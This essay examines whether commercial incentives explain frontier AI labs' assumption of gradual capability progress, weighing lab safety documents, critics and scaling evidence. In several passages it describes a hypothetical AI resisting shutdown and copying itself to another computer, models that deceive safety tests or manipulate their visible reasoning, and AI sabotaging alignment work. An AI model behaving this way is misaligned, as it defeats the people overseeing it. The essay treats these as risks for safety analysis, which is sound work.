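# Do commercial incentives explain why frontier AI labs assume gradual progress?

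## The continuity premise and the charge against it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three want to build systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work, and say that such systems could do enormous harm. Their safety plans differ in detail, but in each the lab builds a system, studies it, releases it, sees what goes wrong, and uses the lessons to make the next one safe. This works only if the next system isn't far more capable than the last, so the labs plan on the premise that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps.

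Some critics claim that convenience, more than the evidence, explains why the labs hold this premise. A lab that accepts it can keep training bigger models, sell access to them, and describe each release as a contribution to safety. Without the premise, the lab would have a hard time justifying its next release. Judging the critics' claim first requires defining the premise, whose meaning is less obvious than it seems.

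### Scaling and iterative deployment

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm feeds the network data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make its outputs slightly better. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

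Developers do control compute (the amount of calculation), data, and the research effort that makes better use of both, and scaling means increasing these inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, cites an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and another that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given language-modelling performance roughly every eight months. Together, these rates imply that the effective compute behind the biggest models grew roughly elevenfold a year.

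Labs spend this much because the returns have been regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as compute, data and model size grow, which means roughly that each tenfold increase in an input cuts the error by the same percentage. The pattern held over six orders of magnitude. But people worry about what a model can do rather than its prediction error, and a small gain in prediction could in principle bring a large gain in ability, so a smooth curve for error doesn't settle whether abilities grow smoothly too.

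Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safe. Millions of users will find abilities and misuses that a lab's own testers missed, and the rest of society gets time to adjust. OpenAI's 2025 web page *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the practice directly to the expectation of continuous progress. Iterative deployment also brings in revenue, which raises the suspicion that labs assume gradual progress for commercial reasons.

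### What "continuous" means

Calling progress smooth or jumpy requires a measure of progress and something to plot it against. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* plots it against calendar time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) It extrapolates the past trend and counts how many years of progress on that trend a single advance delivered at once. By this measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007.

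The most careful version of the labs' premise comes from Shah and colleagues, who assume that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. They explicitly assume nothing about how fast capabilities will improve over calendar time. This assumption, the continuity premise, allows for some surprises, as long as they are fairly small, rare and confined to narrow skills.

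Whether progress looks gradual can depend on whether it is plotted against inputs or time. Suppose a model's capability score C depends on inputs I by the formula C = 10 × log₁₀(I), so that every tenfold increase in inputs adds ten points. A lab that increases its inputs tenfold every two years gains five points a year. If AI systems then take over the research and inputs start to grow tenfold every month, the lab gains 120 points a year. Capability plotted against inputs on a logarithmic scale still follows the same straight line, but the line plotted against time suddenly becomes 24 times steeper.

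If the growth of inputs had instead sped up gradually over a year, from the old rate to the new one, even the calendar curve would have no kink. It would still end up climbing 24 times as fast as before. So progress that is smooth relative to inputs may not be smooth over time, and progress that is smooth over time can still be fast.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not refute the continuity premise, though people often think it would. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a forum essay, treats the two as compatible, and Shah and colleagues agree, because automated research is itself an input. Another essay, *continuous takeoff is a bad name*, attributes the confusion to the word "continuous". Progress counts as continuous even when it is extremely fast, provided that slightly slower progress came first.

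Continuity would give developers intermediate systems to study, even if it didn't give them more time. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why AI safety researchers disagree, makes this case best. If abilities grow continuously, however quickly, an AI that tries to deceive people and does it badly will come before one that does it expertly. Developers who test for deception throughout training would see the score rising. They could stop, study a system that isn't yet dangerous, and try again.

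A commenter on the essay imagined a new training algorithm that takes a system from nothing to the level of a preschooler on the first day and to superintelligence on the second. This progress is continuous, but it seems to make the intermediate systems useless. The essay's author answered that the developers still choose whether to keep training past the first day. That's true, but the value of continuity then depends on the developer watching closely and being willing to stop, and the commenter doubted that anyone could stop under competitive pressure.

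### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument against the labs' plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), MIRI researcher Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's capabilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. Alignment is, roughly, a system's tendency to pursue what its developers want it to pursue.

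Soares expects that some team will eventually train a system whose skills carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. He compares this to human evolution, which never selected for rocket engineering but still produced a species that reached the Moon. He thinks that, at the same moment, the good behaviour the developers trained in will turn out to be shallow, and he again cites evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it worked through hunger and the pleasure of sex. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

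He illustrates this with a fictional lab called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in games and simulations to follow goals stated in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and they conclude that alignment is easy. After the turn, the training that stopped the system from fooling itself about bad outcomes still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown no longer does.

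The core of the argument is its explanation for this difference. Accurate thinking is useful everywhere, so training on many different tasks teaches a system the same lessons about how to think accurately. No comparable pressure moves the system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. Whatever those goals turn out to be, being switched off would usually interfere with them, so a more capable system has more reason to resist and more means of doing so.

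Soares does expect something abrupt, but the argument doesn't need a jump in capabilities. A hypothetical system might gain exactly one point of capability a month. Up to 60 points it accepts shutdown, because training rewarded acceptance and because it couldn't resist anyway. At 61, after the same gain as in any other month, it can work out that shutdown would end its projects, and it can copy itself to another computer. Another comment on *Continuity Assumptions* describes the problem this creates for testing. If yesterday's system had no way of causing a catastrophe and today's slightly better one does, then the two differ in a way that matters, and no one can safely test for that difference by letting today's system try to cause one.

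So besides the continuity premise, the labs' plan needs to assume that safety lessons transfer, meaning that what keeps the current system safe will mostly still work on the next one. Smooth capability growth makes transfer more likely, since successive systems resemble each other, but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI acknowledges this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

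The real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from earlier AI systems transfers to later ones. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what fails and fix it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if this loop works for AI, humanity probably survives, so the cases worth preparing for are the ones where it breaks down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, holds that gradual growth helps little because there will still be a first time when failure would be fatal. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies in a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* that having to succeed on the first critical try doesn't mean earlier failures teach you nothing. That seems right, but it leaves open how much they teach.

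There is now some evidence from inside a lab. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave in new situations has been to read the reasoning they write out before answering. He says OpenAI's ability to rely on this is steadily diminishing. Newer models can do more without writing anything out, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. The method works less well on newer models than on earlier ones, which is evidence against the idea that safety methods transfer between generations. The example also mildly supports the idea that in-between systems give warning, since OpenAI noticed the decline while it was happening, as optimists about continuity predicted. Pachocki expects further "capability jumps" in the next few years, but he means gains from scaling, which are compatible with the continuity premise.

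None of this shows that Soares is right. AI Impacts questions the human precedent because evolution wasn't optimizing for the things humans turned out to be good at, so the leap is weak evidence about a process that optimizes for them directly. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that AI development will resemble evolution in some ways and not in others, and that any workable alignment method will exploit one of the differences. Some people defend the reverse thesis, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the case for that thesis but mostly favors the pessimistic side.

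Soares predicts that systems before the turn will look better and better on measures of alignment, so he doesn't count their good behaviour as much evidence against his view. He admits that this is inconvenient. He may be right, but it means that a lab could keep releasing well-behaved models for years without either side having to change its mind.

### The charge

Written out as an argument, the charge against the labs looks like this:

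1. A frontier lab earns revenue, attracts investment and keeps its place in the race by training and releasing ever more capable models.
2. Doing this looks responsible only if each system teaches the lab how to make the next one safe, which requires the continuity premise.
3. The evidence for the premise is too weak to explain how confidently the labs act on it.
4. People and organizations tend to adopt, or at least to assert, conclusions that serve their interests.
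5. So the labs hold the premise mainly because it serves their interests.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Its first step is hard to dispute. The second is plausible but slightly generous to the labs, since their plan also depends on transfer. The argument rests mostly on the third step, because good evidence for the premise would explain the labs' belief without a commercial motive. The conclusion is about why the labs hold the premise, which could be true even if it is convenient.

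The closest published version of the charge is MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's views, not the whole institute's. It starts from an apparent contradiction. OpenAI says that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it treats this as a reason to learn by deployment. OpenAI also expects that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. These statements clash if "continuous" means slow. If it means "on trend", it offers little comfort, because a predictable trend can still lead to an insane outcome.

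The author's proposed explanation is that OpenAI often does things its own earlier views would have condemned, so its leaders "need to have changed their mind about something to justify those decisions". On this account, they adopted the new view after making the decisions it supports.

The contradiction is partly a matter of wording. Someone who means continuity relative to inputs can consistently expect centuries of change in a few years. But OpenAI doesn't say on its page that it means this, and it describes models growing more useful "steadily over the years", which sounds like a claim about calendar time. So the complaint applies more to OpenAI's wording than to the premise as Google DeepMind's researchers define it. The author offers the alleged motive as an impression and cites no internal document or testimony. The case is that the new view suits the company's needs very well, but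 there could be innocent reasons for that. It is also uncertain whether the view changed as OpenAI says it did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was already iterative.

The MIRI author also objects to how OpenAI treats uncertainty. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles and takes it to mean learning about safety by deploying systems. The author compares this with two advertisements. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee told smokers that the statistics linking cigarettes with lung cancer could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. In 1997 Mobil told the public that scientists would probably have better answers about global warming within a decade. The author thinks all three organizations use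 gaps in knowledge to justify carrying on.

The comparison is fair up to a point. The advertisers used uncertainty to cast doubt on the harm, whereas OpenAI's page names misaligned AI as a danger and mentions "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". In both cases, though, doubt always ends up favouring the product. The author adds that OpenAI applies its doubt unevenly, passing over well-known reasons to expect failure while relying on the unproven hope that AI will help to align its successors. The author concludes that the company should have to prove its assumptions. The charge of unevenness is the most useful part of the critique, because anyone can check it without knowing OpenAI's motives.

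### How an incentive could produce the premise

Step five of the charge is vague about how an interest becomes a stated premise. This could happen in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

The most familiar version is motivated reasoning, which means sincerely reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, by searching for and weighing evidence unevenly. A researcher with valuable stock in a lab might read ten papers on smooth scaling with relief, then search for errors in one on sudden jumps. Such a person says the same thing in private as in public, so leaked emails would not expose the bias. The signs would be double standards in handling evidence and beliefs that shift when the person's stake does. Equally informed people without a stake should, on average, be less convinced that progress will be gradual.

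Selection could lead labs to assume continuity even if no individual's judgment is biased. People who think the next model might kill everyone mostly don't apply to build it, and those who come to think so on the job tend to quit. Those who remain sincerely agree with each other, and their agreement looks like expert consensus. *Continuity Assumptions* makes this explanation more plausible by suggesting that intuitions about continuity are deep, come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science, and rarely change in response to individual observations. If so, labs would acquire the premise by hiring people who already hold it. Employees would have held it before they joined, and those who left would have held it less firmly than those who stayed. The same sorting presumably happens at MIRI in the other direction.

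The crudest version of the charge is that the premise is a strategic statement, a claim labs make in public because it is useful, whether or not they believe it. This version is also the easiest to test. If it were true, a lab's private documents would contradict its public ones, and the lab would describe progress as gradual to regulators and explosive to investors. It would also quietly fail to act on the premise when doing so became expensive, for example when that meant holding a model back until the lab had learned from the last one.

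The last route involves no false belief, only a working assumption, which is a premise adopted because no feasible plan exists without it, not because it is thought well supported. An engineer who has to build safety measures for the next model can't design them for a system of unlimited power, so she assumes a modest step up. A working assumption of this kind would show in a paper's wording. Shah and colleagues write that they "rely on" approximate continuity, and they say that as progress becomes less predictable, adequate protection eventually becomes economically infeasible. But they also offer evidence that the premise is true, so it isn't purely a working assumption for them. On this route, incentives affect the earlier decision to build the next model. The engineer needs the assumption only because somebody has already made that decision, and commercial pressure may well have been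 the reason.

The alternative to all four explanations is that people at the labs looked at the evidence and found it convincing. If so, their views should have changed when the evidence did, and most outsiders who looked at the same evidence should have reached the same conclusion. The explanations can also be true together. A single company might employ a founder who talked himself into the premise, researchers who already believed it when they joined, a press office that finds it useful, and a safety team that can't write a plan without it.

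## The reasons the labs give in their own documents

The three best-known labs differ widely in how much they defend the continuity premise. Google DeepMind's researchers argue for it over several pages, while OpenAI mostly asserts it. Anthropic's best-known statement of its views doesn't really adopt it, and in one place seems to contradict it. The charge that commercial incentives explain the labs' belief depends on the evidence being too weak to explain it, so the quality of their stated reasons matters.

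### Google DeepMind's four claims

Shah and colleagues list continuity as one of five background assumptions behind their safety plan, and they support it with four claims.

They argue from the history of technology that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve the same thing. Thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year go into general AI capabilities, and an effort that size splits into many streams of work on separate subproblems. If progress needs all the subproblems solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one subproblem can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is roughly the sum of many contributions. With a hundred equal streams, one that delivers twice as much as expected raises the total by only 1%. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves fewer big ones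 to find. As a check on this reasoning, they cite AI Impacts, which searched the historical record and found some enormous jumps but concluded that they are uncommon.

Commercial competition is the reason so much money and talent goes into AI, and according to this argument, that investment makes progress smoother. The race between labs is therefore part of the case for expecting gradual progress, as well as a possible reason for wanting to believe in it.

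The next two claims are about AI itself. Scores on broad benchmarks, which combine many tasks, rise fairly predictably as compute grows. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but almost never from guessing to more than 90% correct between one model and the next. Shah and colleagues found only a few jumps that large, and in the two they describe, training compute had grown about tenfold or more.

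Some researchers think that most sudden jumps in AI performance come from harsh scoring. A test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can make steady improvement look abrupt, and a gentler measure often shows a smooth curve. Shah and colleagues report this argument but say it isn't clear that it supports their assumption of gradual progress, because people usually care whether the model gets the answer right. They add that choosing a smoother measure after seeing the jump may be hindsight bias.

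Last, they claim that specific stories about how a future jump might happen look weak. They take threshold effects most seriously. For example, many new abilities might arrive at once when a model's reasoning becomes coherent enough. They answer that other fields have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare there.

This is the weakest step in the paper. Shah and colleagues examine specific stories to find out whether AI differs from other technologies in some way that makes their history a poor guide, but their answer appeals to that history again. If coherent reasoning is an unusual kind of threshold, we can learn little about it from harmless thresholds in other fields. They conclude that the evidence for continuity is "relatively robust", while advising caution because no theory rules out jumps. That seems fair for ordinary scaling but a bit too strong for new training methods,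 which they admit could bring a sudden improvement, though they think it unlikely.

### Which surprises the plan can survive

Shah and colleagues don't need perfect predictability. They can tolerate a sudden improvement if it meets three conditions:

1. It isn't too large. A model shouldn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
2. Such surprises aren't too frequent. The lab has to be able to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
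3. It isn't too general. The improvement should affect a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Generality matters because a model must succeed at every stage of a project to complete it. Suppose a dangerous project has five stages, each needing a different skill, and a model gets through each stage 60% of the time. It completes the whole project about 8% of the time. If its success rate at one stage jumps to 100%, the project's rate rises only to 13%. If all five jump to 95%, it rises to 77%.

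The condition on the size of jumps is less reassuring. Shah and colleagues argue that a moderately large jump is usually survivable because the worst risks involve complex plans, which need reliable performance. But a hacker who fails can often try again. A model that breaks into a computer half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. In their survey of scaling research, Shah and colleagues also note that taking many answers from a model is remarkably effective at getting at least one right. An unreliable model may therefore still be dangerous where failed attempts go unnoticed and have little consequence for the attacker.

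The premise also applies only to gradual increases in inputs, and the labs decide how gradual those increases are. A lab that trained its next model with a thousand times the compute of the last one could get an enormous leap in capability without violating the premise. So continuity protects people only if the labs also choose to take small steps.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to reconsider their plan from the ground up if a very different way of building AI replaced the current one. They also worry about new elicitation techniques, which get more out of an existing model, for example by prompting it to reason step by step. A lab can decide when to use a technique it invents, but if an outsider finds one that works on a model already on sale, every user may suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. This is a particular problem for iterative deployment,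 because the lab has already released the model.

The premise also lets Shah and colleagues postpone work on superintelligence and on goal drift, where a model's goals change as it reasons or learns after training. They expect to see these dangers coming in time to prepare, as long as safety research speeds up along with everything else.

### OpenAI's two arguments for deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI mostly explains why gradual progress would be good. It would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI also wanted to avoid developers having only "one shot to get it right", and thought planning in the abstract was hard because most expert predictions had been wrong. None of this is evidence that progress will be gradual. OpenAI does describe the first AGI as a point on a continuum, but it also warns that AI able to speed up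 its own development could change things surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that starts slowly will probably go fast in its final stages.

In this argument, deployment is a way to make the transition gradual. If people get used to weaker systems first, they will have some preparation for a powerful one. Releasing weaker systems first could be a good idea even if capabilities grew in jumps.

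In 2023 the argument was that deployment would help make change gradual, but by 2025 OpenAI was using gradual change as a reason to consider deployment safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* takes gradual progress as given and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It says that developers would have to practise for the moment when AGI arrives, and treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need, only if progress were discontinuous.

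OpenAI gives little evidence that progress is continuous. It cites no study of the question and relies mainly on the observation that models have become steadily more useful. It says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold, but it doesn't say what evidence would show that it was wrong. The evidence may be missing only because this is a short public statement of principles rather than a research paper. Even so, OpenAI draws a strong practical conclusion from the premise.

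OpenAI does allow for exceptions. If a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, the company says it might limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed and keep the AI itself private.

### Anthropic's different premise

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts scenarios by how hard alignment turns out to be. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic says its job in that case would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

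Anthropic admits that the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes very hard safety tests might be safe, or it might only be acting as if it were. This is close to Soares's worry about good behaviour before a sharp left turn. Anthropic also says it wouldn't want to assume that the methods that fixed earlier problems will fix future ones, even though its research depends on some safety lessons transferring.

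Anthropic says larger models improve predictably, and its founders helped discover the scaling laws behind this claim. But it also says large models differ in kind from small ones, and that the differences include "sudden, unpredictable changes". It gives this as a reason for safety researchers to work on the largest models, which means a safety-minded company has to build them.

OpenAI argues that progress is smooth, so developers should build and release systems to learn from them. Anthropic argues that developers should build large models to learn from them because those models can change suddenly. Since these different premises lead to very similar businesses, a critic could reasonably suspect that the decision to build came first and that the premises matter less than the labs suggest. But Anthropic's argument also weakens the charge that a lab needs to assume gradual progress to make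 its next model look responsible, because it justifies building models without that assumption.

The two views may not conflict, though. General ability can improve smoothly while particular skills appear suddenly, and Shah and colleagues allow for that. The difference could be one of emphasis, with each company stressing the pattern that supports what it already planned to do.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out capability levels and the protections each would require. In practice, a scheme like this needs nearly continuous progress, because a lab has to notice that it is approaching a level early enough to prepare. The current version, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so Anthropic openly connects some of its promises to what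 its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of a major revision earlier in 2026, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better, on balance, than leaving in place commitments that a company won't follow.

### Where money enters the reasoning

The passage on cost looks worst for Google DeepMind. In it, Shah and colleagues call adequate protection "economically infeasible" if progress is too unpredictable. They explain that a lab can handle a few surprises with emergency efforts, but doing so all the time would be too expensive.

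Shah and colleagues mention cost when explaining how much unpredictability their plan can tolerate, but none of their four claims relies on it. Cost would be a bad argument for the continuity premise, just as a shipping company's inability to afford enough lifeboats is no evidence that its ship won't sink. They treat continuity as a working assumption, stating that the plan needs it and then asking separately whether it is true. They also point out that the plan fails without the premise and question a piece of evidence about scoring that favors it, which someone who was rationalizing would have little reason to do.

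More troubling, the passage omits the option of responding to unpredictable progress by not training the next model. Protection becomes infeasible only for a lab that keeps building. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues observe that restraint by one developer may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead, and they leave such governance problems outside the paper. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it means the safety plan starts after somebody has decided to build.

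Anthropic treats falling behind its competitors as a safety risk. It says that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. It also says that buying access to another company's model isn't enough for some safety research, so it has to develop its own. This reasoning could be completely sincere, but a company that only wanted market share could use the same words, so we can't tell from the text which is the case.

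The labs sometimes acknowledge that their interests could affect their judgment. In 2023 OpenAI said it had capped its shareholders' returns so that it wouldn't have an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic. In a single clause of *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic conceded that its work on AI might bias it, though this was about its belief in rapid progress, not continuity. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in a 2023 note that the document doesn't really discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders or employees. He thinks they all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist it needs a long defence. He's right that the document doesn't contain one.

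### Mowshowitz's objections

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both plans in 2025, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* and *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He praises the companies for publishing their thinking and accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he calls Google DeepMind's continuity assumption "scary as all hell" and considers OpenAI's version far too strong.

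He complains that the conditions for a tolerable surprise set no numerical limits on how large surprises can be or how many there can be. Shah and colleagues do give one figure, describing the most worrying jump as one from chance to above 90% on a task, but they give no comparable limit for frequency or generality. A lab could therefore encounter several alarming surprises and still say that the premise had held.

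Mowshowitz also thinks sudden jumps have already happened, at least as seen from outside, and names GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Whether these count depends on how gradual progress is defined. Anthropic estimates that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from about 250 times more compute, so GPT-3 doesn't contradict a premise that progress is gradual relative to inputs. It does show that such progress can still seem sudden to people who see only the releases. GPT-3 is a better counterexample to OpenAI's position, which describes steady growth over the years.

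His best objection, like Soares's argument, holds even if capabilities grow smoothly, because a gradually rising risk can become a disaster all at once when a new strategy starts to work. He uses "phase change" to mean a point where existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He argues that safety methods are most likely to fail when new abilities also make failure more dangerous, because those abilities help cause the failure.

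So he wants the labs to have at least a rough plan for a sudden jump, though he thinks it's fine to plan mostly for continuous progress. If an experiment at Google DeepMind produced a huge leap, somebody would have to raise the alarm despite heavy pressure not to, and he says the company should decide in advance who that is and what happens next. This seems clearly right, and it would take little work compared with the rest of a safety programme. A lab should want such a plan even if the chance of a large jump is only 5%.

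Mowshowitz makes a more commercial point against OpenAI. OpenAI suggests that people saw the release of ChatGPT as good or bad for safety depending on whether they expected continuous progress. He replies that the release mattered mainly because it set off a rush of spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Someone could firmly expect continuous progress and still regret those effects. He also thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a lab uses it partly to work out when to stop.

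### Albanie's defence

Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to the part of Google DeepMind's paper on assumptions, defended that part in Daniel Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). The paper's premise of gradual progress sets no limit on speed, but learning from one system before building the next takes time. Filan asked how anyone could keep up if AI systems took over the research and capabilities advanced rapidly.

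Albanie answered that the lab would measure how much research its models can do and keep estimating how far ahead its current protections will hold. As progress sped up, these checks would come closer together in calendar time. If the lab couldn't show that the next stage was safe, the system would have to stop.

Filan then asked Albanie to suppose that the lab needs new protections every three days, and then every day and a half. Filan argued that at some point human researchers can't invent them quickly enough, so AI systems will have to do most of the safety work. Albanie agreed that in the fast case this is "a fairly foundational component" of the plan. He added that difficulty setting up such a scheme is among the most likely reasons for a halt.

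This makes the defence coherent, but it also makes it depend heavily on something nobody has shown will work. Shah and colleagues call it bootstrapping, meaning that AI systems people have already aligned help align their successors. They point out that it needs systems that are really trying to help. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from doing terrible damage, but it can't make the model do its best at aligning the next one, and people may find it hard to tell whether it has sabotaged the research. If bootstrapping fails, the defence depends entirely on the lab stopping, and what one researcher says in an interview doesn't guarantee that his company will.

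Albanie also said that the assumptions had been implicit in the team's research, and that writing the paper made him ask what evidence supported them and when the team should abandon them. So the researchers were relying on the premise before they wrote out the case for it. This is consistent with the critics' explanation, but scientists often work for years from assumptions they have never written down.

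The documents therefore can't show why the labs adopted the premise. The labs wrote them for publication, knowing that critics would read them. The quality of a document also doesn't prove a company's motives, since honest employees of a greedy company could write a careful paper and a sincere company could post a lazy web page. Readers can still judge the quality of the argument, which matters because the incentive explanation is most convincing when the stated reasons couldn't have persuaded anyone neutral. It is easier to say that OpenAI's reasons fail this test than that Google DeepMind's do, provided the studies behind Google DeepMind's paper are sound.

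## Whether the record of AI progress supports the premise

Shah and colleagues published Google DeepMind's case for gradual progress in April 2025. Their case depends on earlier studies, and a lot of evidence has appeared since. The earlier studies help show whether the labs had good reasons to assume gradual progress when they wrote their plans. The newer evidence bears more directly on whether the premise is true, but it is surprisingly hard to use.

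### What the labs could have known

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 technological trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one leap worth ten or more years of progress at the old rate, and 15 had one worth at least a century. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) applied a stricter test and counted only ten events that abruptly and clearly advanced some measure more than another century on the old trend would have.

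More than half the trends had a jump, but the researchers deliberately picked trends that they thought might contain one. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. The true rate could be much lower, but we can't infer how much lower from an upper bound. The researchers also measured progress against calendar time, so a jump could come from a sudden tenfold increase in spending, which the continuity premise allows for. The historical record is therefore only mild evidence for the premise.

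Shah and colleagues based their claim that scores on broad benchmarks improve predictably on three 2024 studies of AI itself. Owen predicted scores on broad benchmarks for models trained with ten times more compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute the model needed. Ruan and colleagues found that a single number summarizing much of the variation in scores on eight benchmarks rose smoothly as compute increased 100,000-fold.

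These results support the premise, but the predictions are less precise than a planner would like. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. With an error of 20 points, a score predicted to be 60% could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Averages also hide jumps in individual skills. With 17 equally weighted tasks, a 17-point jump on one could raise the average by only one point.

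Still, someone who had read this research in early 2025 could sincerely and reasonably have expected smooth scaling, even without a commercial motive. Google DeepMind's researchers had read it, and OpenAI's staff could have cited it.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that large models have but small models lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Shah and colleagues give two dramatic examples: GPT-3's leap on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a test chosen because language models did unusually badly on it.

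Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most such leaps come from the scoring. Most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used either multiple choice or exact match, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer is ten tokens (words or word fragments) long, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. That is about 11% at p = 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. Someone watching only the exact-match score might think the model had suddenly acquired the skill, even if p had climbed steadily.

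How sudden this looks depends on how often people test. If five successive models each made half as many errors per token as the one before, starting from an error rate of 20%, they would get about 11%, 35%, 60%, 78% and 88% of the answers right. A lab that tested all five would have plenty of warning, while one that tested only the first and fifth would see a jump of more than 75 percentage points.

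Ruan and colleagues think something like this misled earlier researchers. Five models spread across many orders of magnitude of compute are too few to distinguish rapid but gradual improvement from a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues reexamined the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent and could predict them accurately.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that many of the leaps came from how performance was measured, but the leaps can still be harmful. A program with 99% of its tokens right may not run at all, and a hacker needs the whole attack to work. Shah and colleagues concede that the measure showing abrupt progress is often the one that matters, and add that some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no straightforward alternative measure.

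This concession removes much of the support that the scoring argument seemed to give the labs. Developers could still use a smooth measure to predict an abrupt success, but they would need to know beforehand which measure to watch and what level the dangerous task requires.

### Four measurements of a fast year

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and OpenAI keeps its own version. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Taken alone, these figures would make 2026 look like a slightly faster continuation of the earlier trend.

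Anthropic has another version of the index, with very different figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

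The estimate is sensitive to the choice of analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Either problem could exaggerate the acceleration.

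Much of the evidence also comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included, and that they show progress accelerating. If a lab trains a better model every two months but releases one every six, outsiders will see its progress as a series of jumps, even if its staff see more gradual improvement.

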